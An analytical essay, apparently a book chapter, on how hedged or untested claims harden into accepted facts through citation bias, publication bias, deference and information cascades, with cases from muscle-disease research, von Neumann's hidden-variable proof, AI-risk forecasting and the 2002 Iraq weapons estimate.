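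Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for English-language papers that might discuss β amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. He read the 766 papers he found, and 242 of them made statements on whether these molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle fibres. For each statement, he noted which papers were cited in support. The resulting network had 675 citations up to October 2007, of which he classed 636 as supportive of the claim, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical.

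He then compared ten papers that contained direct evidence from patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably contained mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. In two more, the laboratory behind the supportive papers reported that two of the molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in every other disease it had looked at.

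The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, and the six critical ones received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias, meaning that researchers systematically ignore papers that conflict with a claim. Nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical findings. One laboratory never cited its own conflicting paper again, though its members cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

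Researchers can leave out contrary evidence because they forget it, without intending to conceal it. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a psychologist describes how she used to cite three twin studies in her talks as evidence that language disorders are strongly genetic. When she came to write a review, she realised that for a year or two she had been leaving out a fourth study with very different findings. She knew the study well and had collaborated with the people who did it.

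Greenberg's second term is amplification, the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data about it. Most of these papers were review articles. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold. The number of supportive citation paths, chains of papers in which each cites the next, grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, while four papers picked at random lay on about 8%.

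The number of paths makes the growth look more dramatic than it was. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 14 citations and 54 paths, but still only four experiments. However, the evidence looks inflated in roughly the same way to someone reading the literature. A specialist who opened any of the ten papers would find the claim with a reference attached, and might count ten agreeing papers as ten pieces of evidence.

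Greenberg uses the term "invention" for several ways in which writers created facts by citing. In one of these, which he calls citation transmutation, a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. For example, researchers wrote in an early paper that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. Another paper cites that one for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found the claim about timing in 27 papers, stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

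Other writers cited real findings but changed their meaning. One group found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation. Writers also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers 17 times.

The claim about timing also affected decisions. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, and received nine. He found biased citation or invention in eight of them. In one proposal, the applicants wrote that the build-up comes early in the disease, "justifying our focused investigation", and cited two papers. One paper gave this only as a hypothesis, and the other called it likely, citing the first.

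Greenberg did no experiments on whether β amyloid damages muscle, so his network can't show that the claim is false. To see how much the bias mattered, he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings then available. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities", a status he calculated from the pattern of links. Sorting citations takes judgement, and he did most of it himself, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with direct evidence.

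One claim about one disease is also weak evidence of how common the pattern is. In a second case, from cancer surgery, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on removing tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, but only two papers cited an article that questioned whether it works. The researchers who mapped this network doubted the operation themselves and were looking for Greenberg's pattern. Finding out how often the pattern occurs would require a sample of claims that were not chosen because they looked suspicious.

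### What happens to hedges

In 2001, Kelly Horn, an entomologist by training, took five hedged statements from ecology papers published around 1980 and compared each with how ten later papers cited it. In one original paper, an experiment "suggests" that branches damaged by insects drop more of their fruit. In a later paper citing it, plant-eaters "can increase" the loss of fruit. Of the 50 citations, 32 kept a hedge and 18 dropped it. Writers kept hedges slightly more often in discussion sections (68%) than in introductions (60%).

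Dropping a hedge was common but not the norm. Some of the 18 writers who dropped one may have had good reason, since further evidence could have appeared by then. Horn's own result has lost some detail as others have cited it. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, write that scientists who paraphrase hedged claims often omit the hedges. Their statement is accurate, but it omits that nearly two-thirds of the citations Horn examined kept them.

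How much harm a 36% loss does depends on whether writers read the original or only later paraphrases. If every writer copied the previous paraphrase, only about a quarter of third-hand versions would still have the hedge (0.64³ ≈ 0.26), whereas the share would stay at 64% if everyone read the original. In Horn's sample, the share of citations that kept the hedge fell from seven of nine (78%) in the first five years to 13 of 21 (62%) in the last five, but with so few citations the fall could easily be chance. Hedges also came back, as when one writer in 1989 listed lack of resources as an established reason why plants drop fruit and two others wrote three years later only that there was considerable evidence to suggest it.

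A much larger study, *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025), found signs of copying. It compares 13 million pairs of sentences, each made up of a claim and a later paper's account of it. When one paper misreports a claim, later papers that cite both it and the original tend to be less accurate still, which the researchers call a telephone effect. They measured accuracy in general rather than lost hedges, but the same copying would also spread a claim that has lost its "may". Such copying can be hard to see from a reference list. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with writers who know an original paper only through a second paper but cite just the original, so readers will assume they checked it.

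Counting hedges is only a rough guide to how careful writers are, because hedging habits differ between fields. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences, where a proof may need no hedge. Changes within one field are more informative. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell by about 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into use. The drop is consistent with language models removing hedges when they help people write, but the comparison can't rule out other changes in how researchers write, and it covers only machine learning.

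Language models also summarise papers for people who then don't read them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened the conclusions by dropping the limits on who a finding applies to, changing the past tense to the present ("reduced" to "reduces"), or turning a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, for example, dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

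Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. When they told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, it rose to 87, 80 and 93 respectively. None of Anthropic's Claude models differed significantly from the originals, and for the one tested with both instructions, the warning reduced the number from 31 to 24. In summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for medical experts.

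These figures need some care because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was justified, and a change from "was associated" to "is associated" can be harmless. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A patient who asks about a trial wants to know what it means for her, which she can't learn from a strictly past-tense account of the participants. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Later ones may do better, though several of the newer models tested did worse than GPT-3.5.

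Many of the broad summaries kept hedging words such as "suggests" but dropped the clauses that limit a finding to 26 weeks or to a particular group. Readers may also disagree about what the remaining claim means. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, report that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

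### A model of how claims become facts

Greenberg's specialists overlooked critical findings that other researchers had published. Often, nobody publishes such findings at all. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2018), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, worked out how this affects a claim that researchers keep testing. They call a claim canonized when a community takes it for granted and textbooks present it without alternatives.

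In their model, a claim is either true or false, and researchers test it repeatedly. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β. Researchers publish every positive result but only a share, ρ₀, of the negative ones. Readers update their belief in the claim by Bayes' theorem, using only the published results and making no allowance for the missing ones. The numbers of positive and negative results published so far therefore determine how strongly readers believe the claim. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold and the claim is canonized, or when belief falls below a lower threshold and the claim is rejected.

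The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each published positive result multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/α, and each published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. A positive result then triples the odds and a negative one halves them. Suppose also that readers start at a belief of 0.5, that the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, and that the claim is false. One possible history is:

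| Published result | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.50 |
| Positive | 3 | 0.75 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Positive | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Positive | 13.5 | 0.93 |

After four results, belief passes 0.9 and the false claim becomes a fact. Whether this is bad luck or business as usual depends on ρ₀. For a false claim, the share of published results that are positive is

α / (α + (1 − α)ρ₀)

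If researchers published every test of a false hypothesis, 20% of the published results would be positive, and a run of three positives to one negative would be unusual. If they publish only a tenth of their negative results, 71% of the published results would be positive, and such a run is quite ordinary. Three positive results would typically be accompanied by twelve negative ones, about eleven of them unpublished. A reader who saw all fifteen results would put the odds that the hypothesis is true at 27 to 4,096, a probability below 1%.

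Across all possible histories in this example, the false claim has about a 6% chance of becoming a fact if researchers publish every result, and over a 98% chance if they publish only a tenth of the negative ones. A tenth is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative, and had published another 5 of the negative trials as if they were positive.

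The main result is that true claims are nearly always accepted as fact, but false ones often are too unless researchers publish enough of their negative results. How many they need to publish depends on how error-prone the tests are. With a false positive rate (α) of 0.05, a false negative rate (β) of 0.4 and strict thresholds of evidence, a false claim will probably be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones.

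Demanding more evidence may not help. If ρ₀ is below about 0.4 in the example above, the average published result makes readers more confident of the false claim, so a higher threshold only delays their acceptance of it. A higher threshold can even make things worse, because with a lower one, a few early negative results might by chance have been enough for readers to reject the claim. The problem is worse if researchers try several analyses and report the best one. If the actual false-positive rate is 25% and the reported rate is 5%, some false claims could be accepted as facts even if every negative result were published.

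Much of this effect depends on readers not correcting for unpublished negative results. Someone who knew that only a tenth of negative results are published would treat a published positive as weak evidence and a published negative as strong evidence. After the four results in the table, her belief would be 0.33 instead of 0.93. Nissen and colleagues think few people could make that correction, because readers usually can't know how many negative results are missing.

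The researchers are more hopeful that surprise will help expose false claims, because journals may be readier to publish a negative result when it contradicts a well-established claim. For example, early papers on whether animals prefer mates with symmetrical bodies all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common later. When the researchers let the probability of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the claim, far fewer false claims became facts. A false claim accepted as fact will also eventually conflict with other facts.

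### In defence of careless citation

Journals might try to limit the damage from careless citation by insisting that authors cite only work that influenced them. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, argue that this rule would give the same few famous papers nearly all the citations. It would allow substantive citations, which acknowledge an influence, but not rhetorical ones, which an author adds to persuade readers. Researchers can't read everything, so they choose what to read partly by how often others have cited it. If they cited only what had influenced them, they would mostly cite papers that were already highly cited, which would lead still more people to read those papers.

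Bao and Teplitskiy simulated researchers who first cite the good papers they have read, then fill the rest of their reference lists with whatever supports their argument. They ran the simulation with and without this second step, which is called rhetorical citing. With it, citations matched the quality of papers more closely, were less concentrated on a few papers, and shifted to new papers faster. Established ideas were therefore easier to displace.

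This is a good argument against treating every rhetorical citation as a fault, but it concerns which papers get attention, not whether people describe them correctly. A citation an author adds for support can be accurate. Bao and Teplitskiy cite a study of psychology papers in which 9.5% of the sampled citations mischaracterised the cited work, and nothing in their own results suggests that those inaccurate citations did any good.

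The benefit also depends on authors wanting support for different claims. In a live controversy, each side can use papers that the other would ignore, so rhetorical citing spreads attention across more papers. In Greenberg's network, nearly everyone was arguing for the same claim. Rhetorical citing would have left the six critical papers as obscure as they were, because they didn't support that claim.

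### Questions that nobody is testing

Nearly all of this evidence is about claims that somebody had tested and wanted to report. The laboratory's question about its safety tests is different because the study stopped before producing a result.

The canonization model doesn't apply well to questions that researchers set aside, because belief in the model changes only when a new result comes out. If researchers had lost interest after the third result in the table, belief would have stayed at 0.82, below the threshold. Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do lose interest, and suggest that many false claims might be abandoned rather than accepted or rejected. The model alone gives no reason to expect an untested claim to become a fact.

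Citation transmutation carries over better, because it needs no experiments. Some papers stated as fact that β amyloid builds up early, although the papers they cited for it offered only a hypothesis or nothing at all. This case meets the second part of the test for treating a question as settled, because grant applicants relied on the claim, and it apparently meets the third. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because Greenberg doesn't report that anyone decided to stop studying the timing, and later writers may just have assumed that somebody had.

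Citation can turn a hypothesis into a fact only if there is a sentence to cite and a reason to cite it. Many abandoned questions have neither. Few people would cite a paper for the statement that nobody knows how often new species form without geographical separation, so a question like that is more likely to be forgotten than to be treated as settled. The danger is greater when later work can't go ahead without an answer. The grant applicants needed β amyloid to appear early in the disease, because otherwise there was less reason to fund a study of it, and the laboratory's planners needed the tests to predict behaviour before they could cut the trial. Nobody seems to have measured how often untested claims come to be cited as facts. Horn's five statements can't tell us, because they all rested on data.

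Errors about untested questions may also last longer. To overturn an accepted claim, somebody has to run the experiment and get a surprising negative result, or work closely enough on related questions to notice that the claim conflicts with other facts. Inside an organisation there may be no citations to follow, particularly once a claim has reached the fifth type and nobody writes it down.

On the other hand, an untested claim whose source is on record is easier to expose than a false claim backed by a biased literature. Someone who traces the false claim back will find real experiments with positive results and can't see the missing negative ones, whereas tracing the untested claim back reveals that there was no experiment. Anyone who doubted the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage could have looked up the cited paper and found that it said only that they may.

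## Deference and silence taken for agreement

Anyone who doubts a claim can trace its citations back to the evidence, but nobody can do this for every claim she relies on. Suppose a researcher's paper cites 40 others, and each of those cites 40 more. Checking one a day would take her 1,640 days, or more than six working years, and she would have gone back only two steps. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, argues in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that a person can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions she cares about.

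A researcher defers when she adopts a view because of who holds it, without working through the reasons. A biologist defers to a statistician about which test suits her data, and the statistician defers to her about what the measurements mean. Most of what either believes about other specialties comes from deference, and much of it is probably right, because specialists usually know more than outsiders. But outsiders often have to guess what specialists think from what those specialists do.

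### What silence can mean

Specialists seldom announce that they have stopped working on a question. An outsider sees no recent papers whether they answered it or gave up. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.4 that specialists have answered the question, 0.4 that they are still working on it and 0.2 that they have abandoned it. Finding no recent work rules out that they are still working on it, so her credence that they answered it rises to two-thirds and her credence that they abandoned it rises to one-third. The silence is therefore some evidence of an answer. But if she never considers that specialists abandon questions, she will become certain that they answered this one.

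A newcomer may guess the answer to a question from how the specialists behave. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen warns that people who defer to someone often copy beliefs they have wrongly inferred from that person's actions. When the head of research at the invented laboratory moved four people off the year-long study, a newcomer could have concluded that the head trusted the safety tests, when she was only short of staff. The newcomer could have found out by asking her which results had answered the question.

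Silence can also mislead the members of a group about each other. In pluralistic ignorance, most people in a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. The usual example is a lecture that nobody has understood. The lecturer asks for questions, each student keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood.

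Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented pluralistic ignorance about alcohol at Princeton University in 1993. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus at about 5 and estimated the average student's at about 7. In a follow-up over one term, men's own opinions moved towards the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. Some of the gap may have come from students understating their own comfort to a researcher, and attitudes to drinking differ greatly from scientific questions. Still, a research team could misjudge its members' views in the same way if each member doubted an assumption and took her colleagues' silence for confidence.

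### Information cascades

People can also converge on a wrong answer even when nobody hides anything and everyone reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens in an informational cascade, where a person who has seen what others chose does best to copy them, whatever her own information suggests.

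Suppose researchers choose in turn between two methods, A and B. One is better, and at the start it is equally likely to be either. Each researcher runs a small private trial that has a two-in-three chance of favouring the better method. She can see which methods earlier researchers chose, but not their trial results. If her evidence is evenly balanced, she goes by her own trial.

The first researcher chooses the method her own trial favored, so everyone can infer her result. The second also follows her own trial, whether its result matches the first or cancels it out, so her choice reveals her result too. Later researchers do the same as long as neither method is more than one choice ahead.

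Now suppose A is two ahead. Each trial in favour of A doubles the odds that A is better, so the odds are 4 to 1. If the next researcher's trial favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so she still chooses A, as she would have if her trial had favoured A. The others therefore learn nothing about her trial from her choice. The researcher after her faces the same 4 to 1 odds, and everyone from then on chooses A.

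To find how often a cascade is wrong, take the researchers in pairs, starting when the methods are level. Both trials favour the better method with probability 4/9 and the worse one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the methods are level again for the next pair. The cascade starts with the first pair that agrees, so the probability that it is wrong is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

On average, a cascade starts after 3.6 researchers have chosen. A hundred more may then join without adding any evidence. If 101 researchers had instead shared their trial results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Yet each researcher who copies chooses sensibly, since the earlier choices are better evidence than her own trial. Later researchers are worse off because they never learn what her trial showed.

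Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997 by having people draw balls from urns. Each draw had the same two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made them possible.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also use cascades to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. In the example, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many people join. If somebody publishes one trial that favours B, the odds drop to 2 to 1, and the next researcher whose own trial favours B will choose B.

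Scientists publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, so colleagues can look at the trial itself. The model therefore fits research best where people don't read those reasons, perhaps because they are too technical or written in a foreign language.

### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published, in German, a proof that seemed to rule out hidden-variable theories of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. A hidden-variable theory adds further facts about each particle that determine the result, so the probabilities reflect only our ignorance, as they do when physicists describe a gas without tracking every molecule.

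According to the standard story, the philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann found a gap in John von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in 1935, hardly anyone noticed, and physicists kept relying on the proof until John Bell published the same criticism in 1966. Herzenberg, in *Grete Hermann* (2008), asks why physicists accepted the proof for nearly 40 years after Hermann had shown it to be wrong, though the interval was actually 31 years.

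The disputed assumption is about averages. If you can measure two quantities together, the average of their sum is the sum of their averages. In quantum mechanics, some pairs of quantities can't be measured together, and measuring their sum takes a third, different experiment. Quantum mechanics still predicts that the averages add up for any large group of particles prepared in the same way. On Hermann's and Bell's reading, von Neumann assumed that they would also add up in smaller groups sorted by their hidden variables. In such a group, every particle gives the same result for a given quantity, so the average is that result, and the results themselves would have to add up.

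The spin of an electron shows why measurement results can't always add up. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular directions always gives +1 or −1. But measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two always gives plus or minus the square root of 2 (about 1.414), and no combination of +1 and −1 adds up to that. So if the results must add up, there can be no hidden variables that fix them in advance.

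Averages, however, can add up even if individual results don't. Physicists can prepare electrons so that measuring the sum always gives +1.414, while measuring either direction alone gives +1 about 85% of the time. Each direction then averages 0.707, and the two averages add up to 1.414. Someone could assign each electron a hidden +1 or −1 for each direction, and a hidden 1.414 for the sum, and get all three averages right. The hidden values would not add up for any single electron, but no experiment requires them to.

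Hermann wrote that the rule about averages holds for particles that share a quantum state, but that nobody could infer it for a subset picked out by some new feature. Bell made the same objection, calling the rule "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states" and seeing no reason to require it of hidden states.

### Was the proof misread?

The philosophers of physics Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, and Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argue that Hermann and Bell misunderstood the proof and that von Neumann did not assume that averages add up. On their reading, he saw that it is unclear what it means to add two quantities that nobody can measure together, so he defined their sum as the quantity whose average is always the sum of their averages, which makes the additivity true by definition. He assumed instead that mathematical objects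 called operators represent all physical quantities and preserve the relations between them. The proof then shows that any hidden-variable theory must break this link between quantities and operators.

David Bohm published such a theory in 1952, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. Bub describes Bohm's example of a particle at rest in a closed box. Measuring the particle's momentum changes the wave and sets the particle moving, so the measurement gives a nonzero momentum that the particle didn't have before. Bub concludes that von Neumann excluded theories in which measurements simply reveal existing values, which is a significant result, but did not exclude theories like Bohm's.

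Dieks adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every hidden-variable theory. Von Neumann wrote in the same book that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished. He also wrote that quantum mechanics might be false, although he thought this quite improbable.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defend Hermann and Bell. They reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already let us define the sum of two quantities as the quantity that the sum of their operators represents. Under that definition, the rule that averages add up in every subgroup is a further claim that may be false. They also point out that von Neumann himself constructs sums from operators and then applies the rule about averages to them. He concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. But a theory can keep all the experimental predictions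 of quantum mechanics and give up the rule only for the subgroups.

Both sides accept that the proof doesn't exclude every hidden-variable theory. They disagree about which premise a theory like Bohm's rejects, and whether von Neumann saw that he could have rejected the rule about averages. Mermin and Schack have the stronger logical argument, because they need only show that a second definition is available. But Dieks's quotations make it hard to believe that von Neumann thought he had settled the question for good.

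Hermann also accused von Neumann of circular reasoning but later softened the charge. Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, reports that the historian Max Jammer challenged it in a 1968 letter. Hermann replied that he might be right, and that she had mainly meant that von Neumann drew his conclusion too hastily.

### Who thought the question was settled

Whether physicists treated the question as settled depends more on what they thought von Neumann's proof showed than on what it did show. Dieks gives evidence that some leading physicists understood its limits. In 1933 Hermann sent an early version of her criticism to several physicists. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, conceded that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought there were strong physical reasons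 against one. Wolfgang Pauli disliked Bohm's theory when it appeared, but he recognised that von Neumann's proof did not rule it out.

Dieks also has a less dramatic explanation for why so few people noticed Hermann's criticism. Her 1935 essay came out in a philosophy series that few physicists read, and the four-page summary she published in a well-known science journal didn't mention von Neumann. By then, long discussions with Werner Heisenberg had persuaded her that hidden variables were not physically acceptable, and she argued in the summary that looking for them would be futile. A physicist who read only the summary would have had no reason to reopen the question.

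Other physicists did think von Neumann had answered the question of hidden variables. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed a theory like Bohm's in 1927, admitted in 1953 that he had overrated the scope of the proof. In 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote that the question had "received an early and rather decisive answer", and Bell addressed his 1966 paper to people who believed this. According to *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, Bell at first knew the proof only from a book by Max Born, because von Neumann's book had not yet come out in English. He suspected a mistake in the proof when he read Bohm's papers in 1952, but turned to other subjects because he couldn't check it.

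This is deference, but it doesn't fit the cascade model well, because the reasons were in print and some of the people closest to the question were less certain than those further away who relied on the proof. Silence also played a part. Weizsäcker conceded the point in a private letter, so people who read only the journals could not know that members of Bohr's circle agreed with Hermann about it.

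The case is mixed by the three-part test. Physicists had a reason unrelated to evidence for leaving the question alone. After the Second World War, governments funded uses of quantum mechanics, so physicists put off philosophical questions. They never found adequate evidence against hidden variables in general, and Bohm's theory showed that such variables were possible. But it is less clear that later decisions relied on the answer. Most calculations come out the same whether or not hidden variables exist, so the main decisions affected were about what to work on.

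Because Bell did not accept the old answer, he went on to ask whether every hidden-variable theory must allow distant particles to influence each other, as Bohm's does. Experiments based on his work have since ruled out theories in which particles have definite properties and only their immediate surroundings affect them. This result is much more informative than the old answer.

### What physicists believe now

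In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask how they interpret quantum mechanics, and more than 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* gives the results. The most popular choice, at 36%, was the Copenhagen interpretation, which physicists most often teach and which holds that a particle's properties are not fixed until somebody measures them. Another 15% chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and 7% chose Bohm's theory. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

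A student taught only the Copenhagen interpretation could easily suppose that physicists had agreed on it. In a survey, 20% of respondents who had done research on the foundations or philosophy of quantum physics chose it, compared with almost half of the experimental physicists. Deference would explain this gap if most physicists accept the interpretation they were taught and only specialists examine it. But physicists who dislike the Copenhagen interpretation may also be more likely to go into foundations research, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Age doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the answers by career stage and finds a range of views in every generation.

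The survey does not show whether pluralistic ignorance exists among physicists. To find out, *Nature* would have had to ask them what they thought their colleagues believed, as Prentice and Miller did with students.

### Deference among people who study AI risk

AI risk researchers have written a good deal about their own deference. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen warns that deference creates "false impressions that a question is really settled". In *The problem of graceful deference*, he gives an example from his own work. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would give a technical argument about the design of AI systems. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks that many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way, and that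 the group therefore put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous systems.

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, called timelines in the field, raise the same problem. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that nearly everyone's timelines came from the same ten or so people, while listeners counted each timeline they heard as an independent opinion. They might then think the question was "pretty worked out" when they had only heard the same few views repeated.

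In *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and a colleague surveyed 91 users of two web forums about whose views on timelines they relied on most. Respondents most often named themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Four other people made up most of the next group. This partly supports Clarke's suspicion, but anyone could take the survey, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view their own. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that they had no independent view.

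Benson-Tilsen mainly advises researchers to keep deferring where necessary, but to say that they are deferring and to whom. Someone who has changed her probability because of other people's opinions should also give the probability she had before. In the cascade example, if every researcher announced her trial result along with her choice, the fifth might still choose A against the result of her own trial, but the sixth would know what that trial had shown. The evidence would keep accumulating, and a group that started out wrong would almost certainly correct itself.

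In the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai objected that lack of time is a poor excuse for deferring, since people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on the field's main strategic questions before choosing what to do. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of those questions could take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. His reply is persuasive for a newcomer, who has to start somewhere, but less so for a whole field, which can divide the questions among its members so that somebody examines each one.

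People are also often advised to write out their own argument for why AI is dangerous, without looking anything up, and see where they get stuck. They have probably been taking that step on trust. One of the laboratory's planners could have tried to finish the sentence "The safety tests predict behaviour in real use because" and found that she couldn't. She would then have known to ask a colleague, who might have known the reason, so the claim could still have been true.

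The exercise can fail if the writer has learned someone else's argument well enough to fill the page without stopping. A commenter on Clarke's post points out that people who hear technical reasons for a forecast often think they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. The writer might have more trouble if she also had to write down what observation would change her mind, which Benson-Tilsen lists among the things people who are deferring can't easily bring to mind.

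## Uncertainty lost between reports and decisions

A researcher who defers to a colleague can usually ask her how sure she is, but ministers and heads of research rarely meet the person who examined the evidence. They read a summary of a report that several teams have agreed on and somebody senior has signed. An analyst's doubts reach them only if everyone in between passes those doubts on.

### Layering

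Suppose a conclusion depends on five independent premises, each 80% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Layering means building a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. Suppose five analysts write reports in turn. Each takes the previous report's conclusion as given, adds one inference that she correctly judges 80% likely to be right, and writes "probably". Someone who reads only the fifth report will take its "probably" to mean about 80%, but the chance that all five inferences are right is only about one in three.

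The 33% is the chance that the argument holds, but the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. If other evidence would give the conclusion a 30% chance in that case, its overall probability should be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3, or about 53%.

Premises are often correlated, which can greatly change the result. If all five are true together or false together, the chance that they are all true is 80%. A more realistic case is five claims from one informant, who has a 75% chance of being honest and a 25% chance of inventing things. Each claim is 95% likely to be true if he is honest and 35% likely if he is inventing things. Each is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is 58%. The chance that all five are false is about 3%, compared with 0.03% if the claims were independent.

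Correlation can also make the probability that every claim is true lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If exactly one of five equally suspicious people committed a crime, each is 80% likely to be innocent, but the probability that all five are innocent is zero. If each analyst means that her step is 80% likely *given that the earlier steps are right*, her estimate already accounts for correlation, and multiplying the five probabilities gives the correct answer, 33%.

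### The estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no substantial chemical stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had gone back to making chemical weapons after 1991. A commission that the president appointed to find out what had gone wrong lists the estimate's main claims in the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq and adds, "These assessments were all wrong." (The agencies were right about Iraq's missiles.)

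Until December 1998, the agencies learned much of what they knew from United Nations inspectors in Iraq. After the inspectors left, the agencies had no human source inside the country reporting on these weapons. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they appear to have decided that finding one was not worth the difficulty and risk. In their instructions to the people who ran sources, they also assumed that Iraq had such weapons, and asked how much it was making and where it hid the stocks but never *whether* it had any.

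The committee concluded that the estimate suffered from layering in "a few significant instances", and its main example involved a truck. Analysts often have to build on earlier judgments, and the committee did not object to that in itself.

In the spring of 2002, analysts learned that a tanker truck was parked in a small, guarded ammunition store at al Musayyib, a barracks of Iraq's Republican Guard. They identified it as a decontamination vehicle that Iraq's chemical weapons programme had used before the 1991 Gulf War. Cargo trucks came and went. Later somebody levelled the ground, a common fire precaution at ammunition depots that could also hide traces of chemicals. Iraqi officials had stalled inspectors at the same barracks in 1997. The analysts judged that Iraq was possibly moving chemical munitions.

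But a State Department analyst told the committee's staff that the truck could carry water for fire safety, and that people moving conventional munitions also need a fire truck. Iraq was moving munitions at other depots that spring and summer, and analysts thought most of those munitions were conventional.

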